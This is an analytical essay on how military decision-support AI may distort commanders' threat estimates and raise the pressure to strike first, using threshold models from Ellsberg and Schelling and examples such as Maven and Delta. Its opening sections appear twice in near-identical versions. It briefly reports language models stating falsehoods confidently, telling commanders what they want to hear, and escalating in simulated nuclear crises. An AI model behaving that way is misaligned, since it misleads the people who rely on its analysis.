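# How Decision-Support AI Affects Commanders' Judgement of Threats and the Pressure to Strike First

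## What decision-support AI tells a commander

A military decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends options but leaves the decision to a human. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades to plot positions on a map, work out how far an aircraft can fly on its fuel, or warn of incoming missiles. Newer versions add machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from examples, and large language models, the programs behind chatbots. These systems estimate threats, rank targets and propose plans, often with a score or confidence level. Officers and researchers disagree about how this output affects the commanders who read it. Some worry that it distorts commanders' sense of danger, leads them to spend less time thinking, and makes them more likely to strike first when they expect an attack.

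*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report that Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross, distinguishes these systems from autonomous weapons by who makes the decision. An autonomous weapon selects a target and applies force without human intervention, whereas a person using a decision-support system still decides, even if that person does exactly what the software proposes. American policy makes the same distinction. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rulebook on autonomy in weapons, does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks plans.

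### Four kinds of output

An attack warning may report that an attack has begun or that one may be coming. Radar software that detects a missile in flight works from physics. Software that forecasts an invasion has to work from what people might choose to do, and Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) stress in *AI for Military Decision-Making* that nobody has accurate models or directly observed data for that. A flag for unusual activity falls between these two kinds of warning. Startmag's *NATO embraces Palantir to monitor Russia* gives the example of troops from Russia's 76th Air Assault Division, an elite unit, appearing near the Estonian border, which NATO's system would quickly flag. The flag would be correct, but it would look the same whether the division had come to exercise or to invade.

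Object or target identification is a narrower task, in which software labels what appears in drone video or satellite images. Ukraine has such a system, and its defence ministry says it finds 70% of all targets in real time, according to the defence publisher Janes.

Some decision-support tools also rank courses of action, the military term for candidate plans. Ukraine's Central Research Institute of the Armed Forces presented such a tool, Marichka, in July 2026. It calculates the ratio of forces, estimates losses and models possible plans, but *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack* (Amir, 2026) reports that the institute has so far tried it only on test data. In hromadske's *Ukrainian military unveils its own AI system, Marichka*, the institute's head, Yuriy Kliat, says the motive is that headquarters from brigade level upwards now need 6 to 12 hours to decide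 on a combat action. A ranking depends on what the designers chose to count, so a plan that ranks first for low losses may rank third for speed.

The newest kind of output is written analysis from a language model, which can summarise intelligence reports, answer a staff officer's questions or draft an assessment. This analysis may express confidence only through its wording, without a number. Probasco and her co-authors warn that these models can present wrong information confidently and make up justifications for it.

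Probasco and colleagues surveyed mostly American systems and found that developers routinely combine situational awareness, planning and prediction in one product. A commander may therefore see a radar track, a guess about intentions and a recommended strike on one display, in the same format.

### From the sensor to the screen

Suppose a drone films a vehicle at dusk, half hidden by trees, near a road that enemy troops use. A decision-support system might produce output like this example from the ICRC report: 85% confidence that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank and a threat, with a recommendation to strike it with long-range artillery.

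The camera captures only pixels, and only from places where someone chose to fly. Probasco and her co-authors note that sensor coverage and enemy deception both skew military data. A careful analyst would also mention that trees and poor light obscured the view. Unless the designers gave the software a way to record such details, they are lost after this first stage of data collection.

The system next fuses this film with everything else it holds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists fusion among six functions that define a modern decision-support system. Fusion links sensor reports, imagery, intelligence, weather and even social media in a constantly updated store. Suppose the store already holds an hour-old radio intercept from the same wood. The software must determine whether the intercept and the film concern one vehicle or two. Either way, the result is an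 object with a position and a time, usually with no indication that the match was uncertain. A worse problem arises if an intelligence officer wrote up the vehicle after watching the drone film, because the store then holds two entries that rest on a single observation but look like independent confirmation.

A classifier then sorts the object into one of the categories it has learned. It does so by resemblance: in the ICRC report's example, a system identifies a missile by how closely the object matches the things labelled "missile" in its training data. A common method gives each category a raw score and converts the scores into shares that add up to one, by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. With raw scores of 3.2 for tank, 1.0 for truck and 0.5 for tractor, the shares are

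e^3.2 / (e^3.2 + e^1.0 + e^0.5) ≈ 24.5 / 28.9 ≈ 0.85

for tank, 0.09 for truck and 0.06 for tractor. Hence "tank, 85%". But the shares have to add up to one across those three categories, so an object that belongs to none of them must still land somewhere. An inflatable decoy will land on "tank", and the better the decoy, the higher the share.

Scoring turns a label into a threat assessment and can hide most of the remaining uncertainty. The line in the ICRC example contains three claims: that the vehicle is a tank, that it belongs to the enemy, and that it poses a threat. If the 85% came from the classifier, it applies only to the first claim. Suppose, generously, that the chance of a tank is 0.85, that nine in ten tanks in that wood are the enemy's, and that six in ten enemy tanks there threaten anyone soon. The chance that all three claims are true is then 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 46%,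 but the officer sees 85%.

The last step is the display. To keep the map uncluttered, a designer might set a cut-off of, say, 0.8 and show a red symbol for every object above it. Objects at 0.81 and 0.99 then look identical, and an object at 0.79 does not appear. In the American system, the software also passes the target details and the fire order to an artillery unit once a human approves, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe.

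The ICRC report's main concern is this merging of stages. When people did each step, somebody had a chance to object at every one. If one system does them all, the person at the end can only decide whether to rely on it, and an early mistake can run through every later stage as a "cascading error". This description of the danger seems right to me, though staffs without such software lose information too.

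## What decision-support AI tells a commander

A military decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends options but leaves the decision to a human. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades to plot positions on a map, calculate how far an aircraft can fly on its fuel, or warn of incoming missiles. Newer systems add machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from examples, and large language models, the programs behind chatbots. These newer systems estimate threats, rank targets and propose plans, often with a score or a stated confidence. Officers and researchers disagree about how this output affects commanders. Some worry that it distorts their sense of danger, shortens the time they spend thinking, and makes them more inclined to strike before an expected enemy attack.

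*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel's report for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), distinguishes decision-support systems from autonomous weapons by who makes the decision. A person decides when using a decision-support system, even if they do exactly what the software proposes, whereas an autonomous weapon selects a target and applies force without human intervention. American policy draws a similar distinction. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rulebook on autonomy in weapons, does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks plans, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*.

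### Four kinds of output

An attack warning can mean that an attack has begun or that one may be coming. Radar software that detects a missile in flight relies on physics. Software that forecasts an invasion has to predict what people will choose to do, and Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) stress in *AI for Military Decision-Making* that nobody has accurate models or directly observed data for that. A third kind of warning, between these two, flags unusual activity. Startmag's *NATO embraces Palantir to monitor Russia* gives the example of troops from Russia's elite 76th Air Assault Division near the Estonian border, whom NATO's system would quickly flag. The flag would be correct, but it would look the same whether the division had come to exercise or to invade.

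Object or target identification is a narrower task, in which software labels what appears in drone video or satellite images. Ukraine has one such detector that finds 70% of all targets in real time, according to a defence ministry figure reported by the defence publisher Janes.

Some tools also rank courses of action, the military term for candidate plans. Ukraine's Central Research Institute of the Armed Forces presented such a tool, Marichka, in July 2026. It calculates the ratio of forces, estimates losses and models possible plans, though Amir (2026) reports in *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack* that the institute has so far tried it only on test data. The institute's head, Yuriy Kliat, explained the motive in hromadske's *Ukrainian military unveils its own AI system, Marichka*, saying that headquarters from brigade upwards now need 6 to 12 hours to decide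 on a combat action. A ranking depends on what the designers chose to count, so a plan that ranks first for low losses may rank third for speed.

The newest kind of output is written analysis from a language model, which can summarise intelligence reports, answer a staff officer's questions or draft an assessment. The analysis may convey confidence only through its wording, without a number. Probasco and colleagues warn that these models can present wrong information confidently and fabricate justifications for it.

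The same survey, which covered mostly American systems, found that developers often combine awareness, planning and prediction in one product. A commander may therefore see a radar track, a guess about intentions and a recommended strike on one display, all presented in the same way.

### From the sensor to the screen

Suppose a drone films a vehicle at dusk, half hidden by trees, near a road that enemy troops use. A decision-support system might output 85% confidence that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank and a threat, with a recommendation to hit it with long-range artillery. The drone scenario is invented, but the output is an example from the ICRC report.

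An aircraft's camera captures images only of the places where someone chose to fly. A careful analyst would mention that trees and poor light limited the view, but those caveats won't reach the commander unless the software's designers included a way to record them.

The next step is fusion, which joins this film to everything else the system holds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists fusion as one of six functions that define a modern decision-support system. The software links sensor reports, imagery, intelligence, weather and even social media in a constantly updated store. (The other five functions are producing information suited to each user, letting users build their own displays, automating the steps that follow a decision, sharing the store, and exchanging data directly with other military software.) Suppose the store already holds an hour-old radio intercept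 from the same wood. The software has to determine whether the intercept and the film concern one vehicle or two. Either way, the result is an entry with a position and a time, which can easily omit any doubt about the match. A worse problem arises if an intelligence officer wrote up the vehicle after watching the drone film. The store then holds two entries that rest on a single observation but look like independent confirmation.

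A classifier then sorts the object into one of the categories it has learned. It does so by resemblance: a system identifies a missile, for instance, by how closely the object matches the things labelled "missile" in its training data. A common method gives each category a raw score and converts the scores into shares that add up to one, by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. With raw scores of 3.2 for tank, 1.0 for truck and 0.5 for tractor, the share for tank is

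e^3.2 / (e^3.2 + e^1.0 + e^0.5) ≈ 24.5 / 28.9 ≈ 0.85

and truck and tractor get 0.09 and 0.06. Hence "tank, 85%". But the shares have to add up to one across those three categories, so an object that belongs to none of them must still land somewhere. An inflatable decoy will probably land on "tank", and the better the decoy, the higher the share.

Adding a confidence score makes a label dangerous because an officer can take the score to cover everything the label says. The line in the ICRC example claims that the vehicle is a tank, that it belongs to the enemy, and that it poses a threat. If the 85% came from the classifier, it covers only the first claim. Suppose, generously, that 0.85 is the real chance that the vehicle is a tank, that nine in ten tanks in that wood are the enemy's, and that six in ten enemy tanks there pose a threat soon. The chance that all three claims are true is then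 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 46%.

The last step is the display. A designer who wants an uncluttered map might show a red symbol only for objects that score above 0.8. An object at 0.81 then looks the same as one at 0.99, and an object at 0.79 does not appear. The symbol can also lead directly to action. In the American system, once a human approves, the software sends the target details and the fire order to an artillery unit.

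This merging of stages is one of the main concerns in the ICRC report. When people did each step, somebody had a chance to object at each one. When one system does them all, the person at the end has only to decide whether to rely on it, and an early mistake can carry through every later stage as a "cascading error". Staffs without such software also lose information. American air planners have built target lists in spreadsheets and slides, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe as notoriously difficult to keep synchronised.

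### Numbers that look alike

A decision-support system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often events happen. If it puts the chance of attack at 85% in a hundred different situations, attacks should follow in about 85 of them. A sound estimate also has to start from the base rate, which is how often attacks happen in general, and then account for the new evidence.

A classifier's confidence is the share worked out above. It measures how closely an input resembles the training examples for one category, relative to the other categories the classifier can choose from. Engineers can test this share against real outcomes and adjust it until it matches how often the classifier is right, but the formula alone doesn't guarantee that match.

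A threat score is often a weighted index rather than a probability. For example, a score might give closeness a weight of 0.5, firepower 0.3 and direction of travel 0.2. A unit that rates 1.0, 0.9 and 0.4 on these gets 0.50 + 0.27 + 0.08, or 85 out of 100. If the weights for closeness and direction are swapped, the same unit in the same position gets 67. Such an index can still help a commander decide what to look at first.

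In American intelligence writing, "high confidence" describes the quality of the sources and reasoning behind a judgement, so an agency can have high confidence that the chance of an attack is only 20%. A language model can produce the phrase without any review of sources.

Mistaking an AI system's score for a probability of attack matters most when a leader is considering striking first. That decision depends, whether or not the leader says so, on a strike threshold, which is the probability of enemy attack above which striking first appears less harmful than waiting. An 85% match to a picture of a tank and a threat index of 85 are not probabilities of attack, so the leader cannot compare either with that threshold.

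### Misplaced trust, and two ways of striking first

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. For example, an officer might stop watching the drone video because the map already shows a red symbol. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, divide the resulting mistakes into two types. In an error of commission, people act on wrong advice, as when the software labels an airliner as a bomber and the crew fires. In an error of omission, people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. If a detector finds 70% of targets and the staff has stopped looking for others, they risk missing the remaining 30%.

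Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject machine advice that is better than their own judgement. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. On their reading, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. A crew that distrusts its software can also end up firing first.

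Striking first can be preemptive or preventive. Preemptive action is using force because an enemy attack is believed to be about to happen. The usual example is Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, although historians still argue about whether Egypt was going to attack. Preventive action is using force to stop a threat that may arise later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981. The law treats the two differently, largely because of how close the danger is. They also call for different information. A decision about preemption depends on an attack warning and on deliberation time, meaning the time people have to question that warning before they must decide. Prevention requires a forecast of what another state will want and be able to do years from now, and data are scarcest for that kind of prediction.

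### Systems in service

The best-documented system is the American Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 with Google as contractor; Google left in 2018 after its employees protested, according to the military communications association AFCEA. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the system in August 2020 with little success, but by 2022 had made it central to its targeting. A team of 20 was then doing work that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A five-year contract in May 2024 extended the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the military's top operational headquarters (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By early 2026 every combatant command had licences.

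Use of Maven has grown quickly since then. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official, James Mazol, who said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, a period that included the war against Iran. In March the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to make Maven a formal program of record by the end of the fiscal year. The user figures include the National Guard and many kinds of staff work, so they are a poor guide to how many people read threat estimates.

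NATO announced the purchase of its own version of the Maven Smart System in April 2025 and planned to start using it within 30 days (Breaking Defense, *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension*, 2025). Accounts differ on when NATO announced that the system was fully operational. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) gives August 2026, but Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* dates the announcement to 30 June and the milestone itself to 22 June. The August date probably comes from the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), which reported the news on 12 August. The milestone was technical, and further introduction at subordinate headquarters was still to come. The system is cleared for NATO's classified network and can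 run language models from Mistral and Meta.

Ukraine's Delta has seen the most continuous combat use. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI war room just got real* (2025) describes its live map of friendly and enemy positions, its Target Hub module for assigning strikes, and its Vezha module for analysing drone video. In August 2025 the defence minister ordered its use at every level of the Defence Forces. By mid-2026 troops were adding more than 8 million objects to the map each month, and Delta was carrying over 75,000 video streams a day, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. On 24 November, the ministry's *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine's DELTA* (2026) reported that Germany had signed a letter of intent to become the first foreign country with access to the system, but not to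 Ukraine's operational data. The two countries still need a separate agreement on terms. Israel has used Gospel and Lavender to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza.

Nearly all of this work takes place in wars that have already started. In *AI and the Decision to Go to War*, Erskine and Miller judged in 2024 that AI had only a limited and indirect influence on the decision to start a war, but they expected that influence to become more direct soon.

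Critics of decision-support AI argue that its fast, precise-looking estimates make an enemy attack seem more certain than it is, which pushes commanders to strike first. Defenders think ignorance is the greater danger, and that more complete and current information gives a frightened commander reasons to wait. Others expect the software's effect to depend on how armed forces train their officers and organise checks on its output.

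## The case that these systems push commanders to strike first

Most people who hold this view expect humans to make the decision to start a war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI makes war more likely through arms races, miscalculation and machine speed, even though any government is unlikely to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. McCauley (2026), in *Promise or peril*, a paper for the British Academy, also locates the danger in decision support, because such tools could change how leaders estimate the costs of violence and therefore when they go to war. On this view, a leader's decision to go to war may be sensible given the estimate they had.

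### From a number to a decision

In a crisis, a head of government's advisers might bring her a computed estimate that the enemy is 80% likely to attack within two days. Without it, she would have guessed 50%.

The estimate looks objective, and *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) attributes part of that appeal to a growing belief that AI resembles a human mind. A language model predicts which symbol is likely to come next, but its fluent answers lead people to believe that it has weighed the evidence and looked for the truth. A leader who believes this has a reason to defer to the estimate beyond ordinary automation bias. If a human analyst had said 80%, she could have asked him why, and she might have remembered that he had wrongly predicted war twice before.

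The number then anchors her judgement. Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first figure one hears and adjust it too little. She distrusts software, so she marks the 80% down to 65%. That is still 15 points above her own guess, even though marking it down feels like healthy scepticism.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in their memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argue that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". By the time an officer reads the output, the software has already determined which threats appear and which responses appear beside them. Officers also accept output more readily when it matches their expectations, and in a crisis they expect trouble. As the software does more of the analysis, officers reason less for themselves and may lose the skill, which makes them depend on the software even more.

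The memo argues that the options these systems recommend could lead to escalation. Software that optimises for tactical success can rank an aggressive plan first because it gives too little weight to the political consequences. A language model may also tailor its advice to what a commander wants to hear. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite simulated nuclear crises in which leading language models showed a pronounced bias towards escalation when time was short. That evidence is indirect, because studies like the one from King's College, which AI Frontiers discusses, give the model itself control over when to fire and so can't show how a president would treat its advice.

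A bad estimate is harder to correct when time is short. With a week, a staff could rebuild the estimate from the raw intelligence, but with an hour it can check only a few inputs. Erskine and Miller warn that leaders may end up "merely endorsing computer-generated outputs" that they can neither understand nor audit. The US president, who alone has the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, could receive several conflicting forecasts, because the 18 American intelligence organisations will probably build separate systems. Erskine and Miller expect this to make the problem worse, but it could also help, since a leader who sees one forecast of 80% and another of 25% has good reason to doubt both.

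Under these conditions, waiting can look like negligence. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by Dennis Phua for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, uses China's May 2024 exercises around Taiwan as an example. Taiwan reported the ships and aircraft, but governments could not tell whether Beijing was sending a political signal, applying pressure or preparing for war. Phua argues that people need less confidence to respond to a warning than to interpret it. A leader may therefore decide that doing nothing is riskier than taking a limited precaution, such as raising readiness or moving ships. Software adds to the pressure if it keeps a log, because an inquiry after a surprise attack would find the 80% warning in the records.

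Each precaution may be reasonable but still look to the other side like preparation for an attack. RSIS takes the argument no further, and concedes that delay is the greater danger in some crises. To explain how a precaution could lead to a first strike, we also need to know when striking looks better than waiting.

### The strike threshold

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, supplied one. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called the threshold the "critical risk". In its simplest form it needs only two costs. Let L1 be the cost of striking first and L2 the cost of being struck first, and let peace cost nothing. A strike costs L1 whatever the enemy was planning. Waiting costs L2 if the attack comes, which has probability p, and nothing if it doesn't, so on average it costs p × L2. Striking looks cheaper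 when

L1 < p × L2, or p > L1 / L2

With L1 = 60 and L2 = 100, the threshold is 0.6. At the leader's own guess of 50%, the average loss from waiting is 50, less than the loss of 60 from striking, so she waits. At the 65% she reached after seeing the computed estimate, the average loss from waiting is 65, so she strikes. If L1 is 90, the threshold rises to 0.9 and she waits in both cases.

Ellsberg's colleague Thomas Schelling expressed the same test as odds, comparing the loss from mistakenly attacking with the loss from mistakenly holding back. A leader who attacks a peaceful enemy loses 60 unnecessarily. One who fails to attack a hostile enemy loses 100, which is 40 more than the loss from attacking. The threshold is odds of 60 to 40, or a probability of 0.6. With L1 at 90, the odds are 90 to 10. The threshold therefore depends on how much harm a first strike would spare the side that launches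 it.

That saving is largest when the enemy's weapons are easy to destroy on the ground. Ellsberg warned that a strike could then seem rational even on highly ambiguous indications "of the sort generated periodically by any warning system". His example was a plan to put unprotected American missiles at fixed sites in Europe. Soviet forces could destroy these missiles in a surprise attack, so the missiles would do little to deter one. But they would make an American first strike more damaging, which would give Moscow more reason to strike first and make Washington more tempted to do so.

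AI could lower the threshold in the same way, without anyone changing their estimate of the enemy's intentions. Erskine and Miller note that constant surveillance and better ocean sensing could expose mobile missiles and submarines. They think these weapons are unlikely to become massively vulnerable for the foreseeable future, but that doubt about whether they would survive could be destabilising too. However, in a brief in Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), Benjamin Zala suggests that anomaly-detection software could make a state more confident that its forces would survive an attack. Horowitz (2026) expects the states most confident in their ability to retaliate to be the least likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways.

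*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988), an older RAND study, also suggests that software is only part of the problem. It compared the consequences of striking first with those of waiting for the American and Soviet arsenals of the time, and found no undue instability. It also found that simply cutting the number of weapons might increase instability, because the types of weapon and their basing mattered more than the totals.

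### The option to wait for more evidence

Leaders can often delay a strike to gather more information, an option the formula leaves out. Suppose a satellite will pass over the enemy's airfields in an hour and show for certain whether the enemy intends to attack. Let r be the probability that an enemy who intends to attack does so before the leader gets the satellite image. If the enemy is peaceful, she loses nothing by waiting. If the enemy is hostile, her loss is L2 with probability r and otherwise L1, because she strikes once she has the image.

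If r is 0.1, waiting for the satellite costs 0.65 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 60), or 41.6. Striking now costs 60. She should wait, although her 65% is above the threshold of 0.6. Striking immediately is the cheaper choice only when

p > L1 / (L1 + r × (L2 − L1))

which gives these thresholds with L2 at 100:

| Chance that an intended attack comes before the check (r) | Threshold if L1 = 60 | Threshold if L1 = 90 |
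|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

A real satellite pass would be less conclusive. Suppose it detected preparations for an attack nine times in ten and correctly found none eight times in ten when the enemy was peaceful. With L1 at 60 and r at 0.1, the threshold would still be about 0.86. But the second look helps only if it brings new information, and running the same sensor data through another program may add none.

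This makes time more important to the critics' case than the simple formula suggests. A 65% estimate leads to a strike only if the leader believes better evidence will probably come too late. Software that warns her earlier could lower r, which is one reason other researchers expect it to steady her.

### Reciprocal fear

So far p has been a fixed fact about the enemy, but the enemy's leaders have their own threshold, and their estimate depends on what they expect their opponent to do. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether this dependence could lead two sides that both want peace to start a war. He developed the answer in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960).

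His example is a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to. The householder knows this and so has a reason to shoot first, which the burglar can also work out.

Schelling found that calm opponents who know the risks don't drift into war this way. He gave peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0. He then gave each side a publicly known chance of attacking irrationally or by accident. If that chance is 0.2 for both, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. If it is 0.8, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. As long as both chances are below 0.5, worrying about the other side's worries doesn't make an attack more likely. Both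 sides attack if even one side's chance is above 0.5.

Fear does build on itself if frightened people simply become more likely to shoot. Suppose each side's chance of striking is 0.1 plus half the chance it thinks the other will strike. Starting from 0.1, each side's chance rises to 0.15, then 0.175, and levels off at 0.2. If each side starts from the same 0.1 but adds 85% of the other's chance, the figure levels off at about 0.67. That is above the 0.6 threshold from the earlier example, so even a leader who calmly compared the likely losses would now strike.

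Warning systems can make calculating leaders behave like frightened ones. Schelling imagined a system that can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber. For a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A side that grows more afraid of attack will usually accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer bombers, and a false alarm may lead it to attack. Its opponent then has more to fear and adjusts its own system to accept more false alarms too.

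The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the symmetrical version of Schelling's model, if both sides prefer peace to a successful surprise attack, the best bargain would be for neither to have a warning system.

### When both sides run warning software

Schelling's formula for the total chance of attack can be used to estimate the effect of software. Suppose one government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival wants war, and a 20% chance that the rival's software will produce a false alarm and its leaders will act on it. The total is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.2, or 28%. If the rival makes its alerts more sensitive and the 20% chance doubles to 40%, the total becomes 46%, although the rival wants war no more than before. The rival's calculation about the first government works the same way.

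Software can also turn one side's precautions into evidence against the other. Suppose country A's system flags an exercise in country B, and A puts its air force on alert. B's system detects the alert and raises its own threat score, so B disperses its aircraft. A's system then reports the dispersal as another sign of attack. Every observation is accurate, but unless A's analysts trace the dispersal back to their own alert, they will count the effect of A's precaution as independent evidence of B's intentions. RSIS warns of this loop, in which leaders may react to reactions that their own measures provoked. Human staffs can make the same mistake, but automated reporting lets the loop run faster.

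Further problems arise when each side knows that the other uses AI. Erskine and Miller argue that deterrence depends on the assumption that fear, forbearance and human signals guide an opponent's choices, an assumption that becomes less safe when leaders defer to a program. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks, in a brief for Erskine, adds that adversaries may be less willing to forgive a machine's error than a human's. If so, blaming a software error would be a poor way to stop a war that a false alarm had started.

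Mutual warning can also reduce the pressure to strike first, because an attacker gains less when the victim is likely to see the attack coming. In Schelling's model, this benefit can outweigh the added danger of false alarms. He suggested that the richer side might pay to improve its opponent's alert system. But he also warned that some technical improvements could lead both sides to accept more false alarms. The two sides could not easily agree to make their systems less sensitive, because the important factor is how long a government would wait to be sure, and an inspector can't see that by looking at the equipment.

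### Where the argument could fail

The case assumes that software errors make leaders more afraid on balance, which automation bias alone doesn't establish. A leader who trusts the software too much will also trust a low score, such as 10%, and may then hold back when her own instinct was to strike. The software would lead to more first strikes only if its scores tended to be too high, or if leaders acted on high scores and disregarded low ones. The RSIS argument about negligence gives a reason to expect that leaders would treat scores this way, since they don't want to have ignored a warning, but it includes no measurements.

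Evidence could also refute other links in the argument. Experiments can test whether officers defer to a stated probability, and studies of staff work can test whether faster analysis leaves officers less time to question the results. Historians can examine whether leaders who received a warning moved towards striking. One case is the Soviet leadership in the 1980s, which had a computer model, VRYAN, meant to measure the danger of an American surprise attack. Erskine and Miller themselves call the growing role of AI in decisions to go to war "speculative", though they think it inevitable.

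Laboratory games give some evidence that fear of being attacked can lead people to strike first, even without software. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) had two players build up earnings over many rounds. Either could disable the other, wiping out the victim's earnings and any power to retaliate. They found no pure nastiness among the players but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust reduced attacks considerably. Simunovic, in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, found that some people would pay to attack first because they thought they needed to defend themselves, even when staying passive earned them more. Players in a laboratory don't have to weigh the deaths that follow a real first strike, so these results show that the motive exists but not how often it would prevail.

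Fear doesn't always lead to aggression, either. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) models a dispute in which one side's aggression encourages the other's only if conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, aggression by one side makes the other more inclined to back down. Nuclear war would do immense harm, so the model makes a spiral of aggression more plausible in a limited conventional clash. Ellsberg likewise thought that reciprocal fear mattered most when both sides had low thresholds for striking first.

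The strongest objection to the threshold model is that striking first makes war certain, while waiting leaves a chance of peace. When the probability of attack is 65%, striking brings a sure loss of 60 and waiting an average loss of 65, so the model favours striking. A real leader would also consider that waiting has about a one in three chance of avoiding war, and that she would have to answer for starting one. If that responsibility adds 25 to the loss from striking, the threshold rises from 60% to 85%. If it adds 40, she never strikes first, however certain the attack seems.

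The early Cold War offers some support. The American defence paper *Historical Trends on Preemption* examines why the United States never exploited its nuclear monopoly and concludes that the most important reason was probably a strong moral aversion to starting a war. However, that choice concerned preventive war rather than preemption.

Ellsberg's full version can accommodate the objection, because he defined his values to include a leader's attitude to gambles as well as to outcomes. But this means raising L1 until the threshold is close to 1, and a 15-point distortion will then seldom change the decision. The critics can still reply that a score of 97% leaves almost no chance that there is still a peace to protect, so a leader who would never start a war may conclude that one has already begun. The objection is also weaker further down the chain of command. A ship's captain who fires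 on an approaching aircraft may not start a war, and may lose the ship by waiting, so his threshold could be 0.2 or 0.3, which a mistaken score can easily exceed.

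## The case that better analysis steadies commanders

Supporters of decision-support software, like its critics, worry about a frightened leader. They think she is most likely to strike when she learns of a threat late and knows little about it, and when her staff is too tired to question its first impression. Better analysis could give her more time and remove some of her reasons for fear.

Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) says that if AI in early-warning and surveillance systems can extend the time for decisions, it could greatly reduce the risk of escalation that neither side intended. Much of the public argument that AI can extend this time comes from one American general.

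### What extra days are for

In Breaking Defense's *NORTHCOM Head To Press DoD Leaders For AI Tools* (2021), General Glen VanHerck, then head of US Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, imagined a different response to Russia's build-up near Ukraine that March. If software had combined satellite images, intercepted signals and social media to give Washington three more days' notice, he suggested, diplomats could have started negotiating and allies could have prepared before the Russian forces were in position.

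The extra days matter because peaceful responses take different lengths of time. A call to the other capital might take an hour, publishing satellite images a day, and agreeing with allies on a joint threat of sanctions three days. A leader with one day's notice has to do whatever she can at once, including moving forces, which may alarm the other side. With five days, she can try the peaceful steps first and see how the other side reacts.

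Even a long warning may not prevent a war. *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), from the American think tank SCSP, mentions reports that commercial systems predicted events leading up to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. A photo caption in BTA's *Intelligence Embracing AI* credits Rhombus Power with predicting the invasion four months ahead with 80% certainty. One correct forecast also can't show how reliable the system is without a list of its other forecasts.

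### The Northern Command experiments

Northern Command tested its software in the Global Information Dominance Experiments. The first was a tabletop exercise on how commands would cooperate if they had AI-enabled early warning, according to FedScoop's *Northern Command using data platform to better detect incoming threats*. The second added live data sharing. The third, in July 2021, involved all 11 combatant commands in a scenario that began before a conflict with an unnamed major power. Much of it concerned disruptions to supply lines, such as the loss of the Panama Canal. The Watch (2021), a military magazine, reports that real forces responded to simulated threats.

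VanHerck explained the warning method to reporters afterwards. Software learns the usual number of cars in a car park near a place of interest and raises an alert when the count changes by more than a set amount. Staff can then use a satellite to take a closer look. He said his command had done this for over a year and had gained days of warning, rather than minutes or hours (*NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing*, 2021).

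Those days come mostly from removing a delay. VanHerck said that the technology wasn't new and that existing satellites and radars already collected the information, but analysts sometimes spent days on it before sharing it. Staff had left about 98% of the data from one radar network unanalysed, and a program called Pathfinder could now process all of it. This is easier to believe than a claim to foresee intentions. If an image used to wait three days for an analyst, software that checks it within minutes can save most of that time, although an image of a full car park still doesn't show why people have come to work.

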